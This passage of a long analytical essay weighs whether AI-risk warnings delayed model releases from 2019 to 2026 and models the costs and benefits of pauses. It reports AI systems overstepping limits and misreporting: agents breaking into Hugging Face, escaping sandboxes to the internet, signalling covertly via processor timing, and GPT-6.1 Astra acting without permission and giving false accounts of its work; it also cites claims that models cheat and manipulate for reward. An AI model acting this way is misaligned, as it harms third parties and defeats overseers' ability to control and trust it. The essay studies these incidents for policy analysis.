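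Anthropic's first Claude is the clearest case of a delay that the community caused. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It released Claude in March 2023, when the best public models had nearly caught up.

The public therefore waited up to a year for Claude, but only about half a year for ChatGPT, a similar product. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's work on Claude helped speed up ChatGPT's release, even while Anthropic was holding Claude back.

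OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. The system card, a document on the model's risks, describes six months of safety research and testing, and lists the danger of speeding up the race between AI developers as one reason for the wait. Forecasters OpenAI consulted thought that waiting another six months would reduce this danger, but OpenAI didn't wait. Part of the seven months went into teaching the model to follow instructions, without which few people would have paid for it. Users of Microsoft's Bing also had GPT-4 from February. Fear of AI may have added a few months, but probably not all seven.

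### A letter, a bill and an open model

The pause letter of March 2023 did not stop any laboratory. In May, two months into the six-month pause the signatories had asked for, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, was setting up a new AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so for a while OpenAI did what the signatories asked, apparently without changing its plans.

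The letter may have had slower effects through governments. Later in 2023 the United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety and founded the institute that now tests models such as Astra. Outside tests can delay a release, but nobody has shown that the letter delayed any particular model.

California's bill SB 1047 also delayed nothing, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill, co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. One of Newsom's reasons for the veto was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

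SB 1047 never became law, so it can't show that the community held AI back. Even if it had taken effect, it might not have caused a delay, since the leading laboratories had already promised to write the kind of safety plans it required. A weaker law, SB 53, passed a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but doesn't make them wait before a release.

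In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's release of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run on their own computers, to allow more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The launch was days away, and OpenAI had already postponed it once that summer, when Altman said that his researchers had made an unexpected advance. He explained the second delay by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", which The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* also reported.

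The second delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI's tests of the model included training a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and even that copy stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The AI risk community had asked for this kind of test, so it deserves much of the blame or credit for the delay. People could already download Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the same week, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted. Kimi K2 was far too big for a home computer, whereas the smaller of OpenAI's two models runs on a good laptop. Companies with their own servers could use Kimi K2 and lost almost nothing by the delay, but hobbyists had to wait about three weeks for the smaller OpenAI model.

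### The models Anthropic withheld in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners because it could find security flaws in software without human help (Claw Times). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version to the public in June, and that Dianne Penn, its head of product management, called the company "deliberately more conservative" about that launch.

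The public waited about two months for a model of this strength. In the meantime, some of the partners used it to repair their software, which gave the rest of the public some protection. Even a company that had never heard of extinction risk might hesitate to sell a tool for breaking into computers, but Anthropic was probably stricter because its founders had spent years preparing for models with dangerous abilities.

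Fable 5 also came out in June, and its two restrictions had different causes. Anthropic blocked biology questions before anyone had misused the model, which is the kind of precaution Andreessen complains about. The complete shutdown followed the US order against foreign users, and an order based on nationality has more to do with rivalry between countries than with AI escaping human control. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1, so the gap lasted less than three months.

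### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI stopped much more of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models from working in any research run where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked and restarted these tasks one at a time. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it meant to release next. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

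The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, 2026).

The other reason for the delay, besides the break-in, was that early tests suggested Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability.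 Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview for the same reason in the spring, so that description is right only if slowing a model means slowing work on it.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out late by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and released Astra on September 3, so the pause delayed the release by at most about six and a half weeks. During that time, users went without a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but they could still use OpenAI's older models and its rivals' products.

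Some restrictions remained after the delay ended. At launch, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking skills and warned that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A security team looking for holes in its own network might therefore have waited longer than a bank that wanted better spreadsheets.

Anthropic at first told Axios that it didn't need to follow OpenAI in pausing, because its guardrails prevented the behavior that might require such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outsiders and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The statements conflict unless Anthropic meant only that it didn't have to stop as much as OpenAI. No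 Anthropic product is known to have come out late as a result, and Fable 5.1 came out the day after the disclosure.

### The September pause and the shelved model

After one of its models got onto the internet on September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then restarted training on October 1 (The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

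Before OpenAI resumed training, it had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. In one experiment, agents that shared no network connection sent each other messages by changing how long a processor took to load data. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring.

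OpenAI also now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, with no live connection, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It didn't explain which safeguards would be enough. The pause itself delayed later models by 11 days at most. Training offline could be a bigger setback if agents that learn on old copies of websites turn out to be worse at using real ones, or no setback if OpenAI is right that training doesn't need the live internet. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*).

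OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on September 28 that it would not. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model did things it had no permission to do and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

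OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 in place of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the gap at nearly two months, counting from the cancellation. But GPT-6.1 Astra would not have reached users before October, so they waited between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on the release date OpenAI had planned.

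Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives a good idea of what customers were waiting for. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, about 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, and cost an average of $4.00 per task instead of $6.24. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have improved on GPT-6 Astra by less. Customers who wanted a stronger model could already buy access to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. OpenAI had also released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the cancellation (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

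The consumer surveys give an upper limit on the loss. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have been worth as much to every American user as the whole rise in the value of chatbots between July 2025 and March 2026, or $26.50 a month. A seven-week delay would then have cost them about $4.7 billion. The true figure must be far lower, because one update rarely adds as much as eight months of progress by a whole industry, and OpenAI at first offered GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers, companies and schools.

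Responsibility for this delay is hard to divide. Any business would hesitate to sell an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. But researchers who feared losing control of AI did much to develop the tests for such behavior, and without those tests OpenAI might have learned about the problem from its customers.

### Delays with other causes

Europeans have waited longer for some AI products than anyone waited for OpenAI's in 2026. Bard reached the European Union in July 2023, almost four months after its first release, because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information. Apple withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025, five months after their American launch, and blamed a competition law. Meta's AI assistant reached Europe about a year and a half after the United States, following a dispute over training on people's posts.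 Like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, these delays had nothing to do with fears of extinction. The EU has about 450 million people, many of whom had other chatbots to use during the delays.

Shortages can also hold back AI. GPT-5, released in 2025, had less pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a lack of chips and to cheaper ways of improving a model, though some people took it as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Josh You, an analyst at the research organization Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed 800,000 chips for months, so it would not have been possible in 2025, however enthusiastic people were about AI.

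Governments can also ask for a pause for their own reasons. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinates with the agency. *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), a news digest from Ghosts in the Machine, cites the New York Times for this. The laboratories had privately reported findings that alarmed officials responsible for encryption, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. The agency was worried about secrets and payments, not superintelligence. A long pause could still harm the public, because the same research helps engineers replace weak encryption before criminals break it.

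### The delays compared

The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how far the AI risk community caused each delay. "Some" means the delay would probably have happened without the community but might have been shorter.

| Case | Length | Stated reason | What users went without | Community's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Almost 9 months | Misuse, such as fake news | The full version of a text generator | Large |
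| LaMDA, 2021–2023 | 22 months | Safety and fairness standards | A Google chatbot | Little |
| First Claude, 2022–2023 | Up to a year | Wish not to speed up AI | A chatbot, until ChatGPT came out | Nearly all |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Part of 7 months | Safety research and testing | A stronger model than the first ChatGPT | Some |
| Pause letter, 2023 | None | Loss of control and other risks | Nothing | No delay |
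| SB 1047, 2024 | None | Mass casualties or similar damage | Nothing | No delay |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | About 3 weeks | More safety tests | A model to run at home | Large |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 2 months | Ability to find security flaws | Anthropic's strongest model | Some |
| Fable 5 shutdown, 2026 | Under 3 months | US order against foreign users | The model itself | Little |
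| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Up to 6½ weeks for Astra | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | GPT-6 Astra | Some |
| Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Several weeks | Security and alignment | Nothing known | Some |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | 11 days | A model's access to the internet | Nothing at once | Some |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | 2½ to 7 weeks | Unauthorized actions and false reports | A better and cheaper Astra | Some |
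| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Almost 4 months | Privacy | A Google chatbot | None |
| Apple's AI features in the EU, 2024–2025 | 5 months | Competition law | AI features on iPhones | None |
| Meta's assistant in Europe, 2023–2025 | About 18 months | Privacy | An assistant in Meta's apps | None |
| NSA request, December 2026 | Not known | Threat to encryption | Some research on cryptography | None |

Adding up the months of delay would be meaningless because the delays to Claude and GPT-4 overlapped, and someone who had one of them hardly needed the other. When a single company holds back a model, its customers can also turn to its rivals. That helped them little in 2022, when very few companies had a good chatbot, but a lot in the autumn of 2026.

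The table can also miss delays that nobody announced. A researcher may have refused a job at OpenAI, or a director may have dropped a project. There may be many such cases, and they could matter more than a famous three-week postponement. But critics who rely on them need evidence that they happened, and so far have offered very little.

### Warnings and incidents

Before 2026, the delays the community did most to cause were based on predictions. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, nobody had used it to spread fake news on a large scale. Anthropic held Claude back because it feared a race that had hardly begun. In 2026, most of the delays followed something a model had already done. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company before the summer pause, and a model had reached the internet before the September pause. GPT-6.1 Astra had misbehaved in tests, which is weaker evidence than a real attack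 but much stronger evidence than a prediction.

The difference matters for Andreessen's accusation. If a company delays a useful model because of a danger that turns out to be imaginary, the people who talked about the danger share the blame. They are much harder to blame when the company stops training because its own agents have broken into somebody else's computers. A critic who calls that delay a mistake would have to argue that OpenAI should have kept training while it looked for the cause.

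Companies do stop after accidents even when no one is worried about extinction. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise then took all its driverless cars off American roads. It began to return in spring 2024 with human drivers. A company whose software had hacked a third party would probably have paused in 2026 even if Yudkowsky had never written about AI risk.

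Without the warnings about AI risk, though, OpenAI might have paused for less time. An ordinary security team might have closed the hole, apologized to Hugging Face and restarted the training within a week. OpenAI instead demanded stronger evidence that its models were aligned throughout training, an idea from the AI risk community. Its framework also had a "Critical" level ready for Astra, because people had imagined such a model years earlier. Nobody knows what a less worried OpenAI would have done, so nobody knows how much of the summer delay came from these warnings.

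The community may even have helped cause the incidents. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill, and laboratories run such tests partly because people warned them to look for dangerous abilities. Without the test, there might have been no break-in in July and no pause. But agents with the same abilities and habits would still have existed, and the first break-in might have come later, from a stronger model that a customer was using.

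### What the overall trend can rule out

AI progress sped up after warnings about the technology became much louder in 2023, which suggests that fear did not slow it a great deal. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of model capability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

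METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs to finish the task. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months, which is still faster than the trend since 2019.

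These figures make a very large slowdown hard to believe. Epoch's numbers imply that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. If warnings had halved the speed of progress after that, models would have gained 30 points a year without them instead of 15, nearly four times the earlier rate. Anyone who believes this has to explain where the extra progress would have come from.

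A smaller slowdown could easily have escaped notice because other changes were speeding up progress at the same time. From late 2024, companies trained models to reason at length before answering, which greatly improved the models' scores, and investment in chips grew enormously.

Suppose warnings delayed the whole industry by three months between April 2024 and September 2026. At 15 points a year, the best score would have risen by about 36 points in those 29 months. Without the delay, the same rise would have taken 26 months, a pace of nearly 17 points a year. A difference of 2 points a year is too small to recognize. Epoch estimates the recent pace at 15 points a year in one analysis and 14 in another, and nobody has a measurement of the pace without warnings to compare with either estimate.

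The index also tracks the best model from any company, so a pause at OpenAI may not affect it if Anthropic has an equally good model. And it can't show whether hospitals or schools took longer to use the models they already had.

Precautions can slow AI work without an announced pause or a missed launch date. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If everything a laboratory did required that much extra computing, the same chips would get about a sixth less work done.

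## Whether extra time makes AI safer

Delay lowers the danger only if somebody uses the time well. Suppose a laboratory stops all research for a year and then carries on as before. Its customers would have waited a year longer for better AI, and the laboratory would know no more about controlling its next model than before.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists what could happen in an extra year. Safety researchers would get more done. Relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind quickly, as it did about the pandemic in February 2020. Eight billion people would live through the year, and only a tiny part of their time would need to go into the problem. These are all reasonable hopes, but the first is the easiest to study, because we can at least ask how much protection a month of research provides.

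### Danger per month and danger per advance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, because it could act against its makers' intentions in any month. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares them to mountaineering, where both each day at altitude and each stretch of the climb are dangerous.

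Suppose a laboratory plans four advances. To use invented numbers, each advance adds 2 percentage points of hazard, and each new model adds another half point a month until the next one replaces it.

- With three months between advances, the accumulated hazard is 4 × 2 + 12 × 0.5 = 14 points.
- With six months between advances, it is 4 × 2 + 24 × 0.5 = 20 points.
- If safety research in the added time halves both kinds of hazard, it is 10 points.

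Slowing down by itself increases the risk, because the laboratory still takes every step and spends longer with each model. It helps only if safety research advances enough to outweigh the risk from the extra months.

Gan calculated how much two real proposals would raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieved nothing. A rule that held capability research to 7.7% of a laboratory's compute would raise it by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that made laboratories do their research with models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows them most at the end, when the newest model is most dangerous.

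### What a month of pause is worth

These figures come from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's preprint of November 2026. Like his model of racing laboratories, it covers the transition from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, but it follows only one laboratory. At full speed, the laboratory devotes 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.

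Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and whatever researchers learn this month also protects every later model. In the main scenario, a month of research at the usual 5% lowers all later hazard by 8.3%. This gives a formula for the value of a short pause:

hazard removed per month = knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead − monthly hazard of the current model

At the start, the hazard still ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the current model is fairly harmless:

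0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117

The first month of a pause therefore removes nearly 12 points of accumulated hazard. Later months help less because the current model is more dangerous and less danger is left to prevent. From month 15.9 on, a pause does more harm than good.

The value of a pause also depends on how the laboratory uses the freed compute. If all of it goes to safety research, the first month removes more than 25 points, and a pause remains useful until month 16.7. If all of it goes to customers, a pause remains useful only until month 14.8.

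Gan derived the 8.3% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not from observing safety researchers. The project judged that strict outside assessment of laboratories would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for that to hold. The model therefore can't be evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%, because it assumes this.

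### Thirty months to make the last model safe

Gan then imagines a regulator who promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed about 5 points a month and that no model will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a foreign rival from taking the lead. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the laboratory has 30 months to finish.

Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. That is within the time limit, but the laboratory also has to build the model. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the hazard ceiling and the time limit.

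He offers one plan that could work. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then develops the same models at the same pace, but a year later than it otherwise would have. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it and the rest can go to safety. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

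| | Full speed | A year of safety research first | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| Months of safety research alone | 0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| Value of services lost over two years | None | All | About half |
| Value of services lost over five years | None | 13% | 4.1% |

Under the middle plan, customers get no AI services for 30 months, so for people who use chatbots now, it would be more like a ban than a pause in training. The five-year loss is only 13% because the services that follow are so much more valuable.

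The laboratory would also have to keep doubling its compute with no customers to pay for it. Gan assumes that compute grows anyway, but OpenAI already owes far more for computing than it earns and could hardly manage that growth without government money. The cheapest plan is more realistic because it gives customers 39% of the compute after the first 7.5 months, but it requires safety research to be as productive as Gan assumes.

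The 40% and the year a rival would need to catch up are the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. So are the 18 months and the 75%, which Gan's racing model also uses. Gan notes that other forecasters put the danger much lower. One group estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the median in surveys of AI researchers is 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the first month of a pause would remove about 0.9 points of hazard instead of nearly 12, while customers would lose just as much. The paper is a preprint, so other economists may still find mistakes in the algebra and code, which Gan produced with help from Anthropic's Claude.

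### How much safety research achieves

The productivity of safety research is how much a month of it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Gan writes that nobody has measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it directly, since no catastrophe has happened yet.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a short delay can be useful. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September 2026 to repair weaknesses in its research systems, though outside testers soon found more. Such repairs make it harder for a misaligned agent to escape, but they don't make the agent less misaligned.

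The evidence on alignment is discouraging. In a series of lectures from November, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When companies penalize cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. A fix that only hides the problem could be worse than none, because it might persuade a company to go ahead.

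Even so, Christiano thinks AI companies should probably slow down now. He wants time to build the security, governance and risk management that would let people stop later, when stopping matters most. His case for delay differs from Gan's, and it could hold even if alignment research made little progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also wants more time, because he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if built in 2027. That is a good reason not to build it then, but it doesn't show that another year would produce a plan.

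AI could greatly speed up safety research by doing the research itself. Christiano expects AI to automate AI research soon, as it has begun to do in mathematics. But alignment research is harder to check than mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, while nobody can be sure in advance that an alignment method will work on a stronger model. The AIs doing this research would also be the same kind of agents that cheat to get high scores, and they might produce safety results that only look good.

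More copies of an AI researcher may also help less than one would expect. In Gan's model, increasing safety research's share of compute 20-fold makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumed these diminishing returns, and AI with better ideas than human researchers might avoid them.

### Pausing now or later

Amodei argued that researchers learn little from weak models. If so, and if only one pause is possible, it might be better to save it for stronger models. Gan tested this with a hypothetical 12-month pause in which all the freed compute goes to safety research. He varied whether such research becomes more productive as models improve, and whether knowledge from early models still applies to later ones.

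| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, where it lowers the risk by 3 points. A pause that starts too late can do far more damage. With constant productivity and lasting knowledge, a pause that begins after month 16.7 raises the risk. In practice, nobody will know exactly which month it is.

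The 2026 forum post *ai pause the case for asap* adds practical reasons to start a pause early. It argues that nobody can stop an industry at a precisely chosen moment, and that AI will keep getting more dangerous while people try. It also says that a pause now would create the means for another one and show the public that governments can control technology.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether practice helps. One pointed out that many people came to resent the measures against Covid, which might make the next pandemic harder to fight. Another saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. A third believed that the government restrictions on new models that summer already amounted to a pause, and predicted that nobody would do anything useful for safety while it lasted.

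### Compute overhang

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that pauses for a year has four times as much compute when it resumes. The AI Futures Project warns that a compute overhang like this could lead to a sudden jump in capability when an international agreement ends.

Gan found that a pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if the laboratory learns nothing about safety during it. In this scenario, the laboratory pauses for the first 12 months and then develops AI as fast as its larger stock of chips allows. Waiting adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard, but the laboratory then spends less time with each of the most dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the risk rises instead.

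This result depends on the assumption that a step is no more dangerous when a laboratory takes it quickly. People who worry about an overhang think quick steps are more dangerous, because researchers need time to notice what is wrong with one model before they build the next. Gan accepts that if they are right, catching up faster could add to the risk.

His plan for a year of safety research avoids the jump by limiting the compute used for capability research after the restart. A regulator would therefore have to keep enforcing limits after the pause, when every company has spare chips and good reason to use them.

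Grace discusses a related argument, that fast progress now makes later progress smoother and so prevents any one company from getting far ahead. She is unsure whether it is right and knows of no decisive analysis.

### Rivals and the most careful companies

Grace summarizes three objections that Scott Alexander raised to slowing AI:

1. The slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, so more reckless people would build powerful AI first.
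2. It is extremely hard to coordinate the whole world.
3. It would turn AI researchers against the AI risk community, which needs their goodwill to get laboratories to take safety seriously.

She answers the second by pointing out that countries have often adopted similar restrictions, such as those on human cloning, without a world government. She thinks the third is mistaken because many AI researchers fear the technology themselves and people outside the community can ask for caution too.

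She answers the first with a small two-player game. A player who builds AI loses 1 point. Building it also has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both players lose 10. If they survive and only one has built AI, that player takes 10 from the other. The table shows your average result as one of the players.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

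Each player's best choice is to match its rival, so both can safely hold back if they trust each other. With the same payoffs, each player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. At the 5% to 10% that researchers typically estimate, the game would be an ordinary arms race.

But Grace made up the payoffs, and 10 points is a small penalty for extinction. If each player lost 100 points in a catastrophe, then once the risk passed about 8%, a player would do best to hold back if their rival did. Whether AI is an arms race therefore depends on how bad the players think extinction would be, as well as how likely they think it is.

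In another of her models, your rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the benefit of your safety research also reaches the rival's AI. Even if unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, your best choice may be to put all your effort into safety research, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than your chance of finishing first. But this result holds only if a reckless rival would use your research.

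*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) gives some support to Alexander's first objection. It models a leading country competing with one six months behind. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the risk from its own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the risk to the world from 80% to 97%. This happens because the leader slows down just when its models are most dangerous, which gives its rival time to build equally dangerous ones. If the leader instead puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the world's risk falls to 41%. The objection therefore applies more strongly to some kinds of slowdown than to others.

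### How long a pause could last

In Gan's model, if the leading country stopped alone, the follower would overtake it after 12 months, twice as long as the original six-month lead. The 12 months is the AI Futures Project's estimate, and Gan chose the rate of copying between countries to fit it. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower catches up, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

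He compared three kinds of pause with a race in which neither country slows down. Both countries do safety research throughout the mutual pauses.

| | Risk to the world if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other | Risk if the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
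| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the first column, a one-year pause helps almost as much if the follower doesn't join. An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause. But that column assumes that whichever country finishes first can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe, for example by intervening against it. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79% even if both countries pause for two years, unless the follower also does better safety research.

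If both countries comply with a mutual pause, neither overtakes the other. The danger is that one cheats, which gets easier with time because both keep acquiring chips. At the start, a secret program in the follower's country would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors would have to find it sooner, so inspections would cost more. In Gan's main example, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth from month 18.9, and the countries would then stop cooperating. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

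| Change | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cooperation never starts |

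The months are only illustrations, because Gan chose the inspection costs and the value each country places on winning. The general point is more reliable. Two countries that keep buying chips during a pause have less and less time to respond to cheating, even if their best models stay the same. An agreement that also limited chips should last longer.

He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, although the leader in his simulation still reaches the most powerful AI first. If governments cared only about who finished first, the follower would gain little by cheating.

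### Whether a pause would end

In November 2026, wolajacy argued for going ahead partly out of fear that AI research would never recover from a pause. That fear dates back to at least 2022, when Grace wrote that it "sounds so wild to me" that she must be missing part of the argument.

But she also believes that regulation and public distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She says US regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. She uses this example to argue that societies often hold back valuable technologies, but it also shows that a precaution can last for decades and may lead to many deaths. Unlike those vaccines, AI is already in wide use, so a pause seems more likely to last too long than to become permanent.

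Suppose a permanent pause would be as bad as a catastrophe. Gan's figures for a 12-month pause devoted to safety can then be used to calculate how high the risk of the pause becoming permanent would have to be for it to do more harm than good.

| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Risk after the pause | Chance of permanence that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 71% |
| 50% | 8% | 46% |
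| 10% | 1% | 9% |

The table assumes that safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario. If it were less productive, a smaller chance of the pause never ending would be enough to make it a mistake. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at around 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, so he could support this pause even if he thought it had a 40% chance of never ending. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to be more than 90% sure that the pause would end to support it.

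## How to weigh lives lost by waiting against the risk of catastrophe

If AI could cure most diseases, a year's delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that might have been prevented. If it caused human extinction, it would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from being born. How long we should wait depends heavily on whether those later generations matter. On the impersonal view, we should also count people whose existence depends on our choice. On the person-affecting view, we should count only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom has worked through both views and reached very different answers.

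### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with the potential lives lost because humanity has not yet settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. This seems like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

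Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can delay a technology by only years or decades. Suppose humanity's future would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally good. One percentage point of extinction risk then costs, on average:

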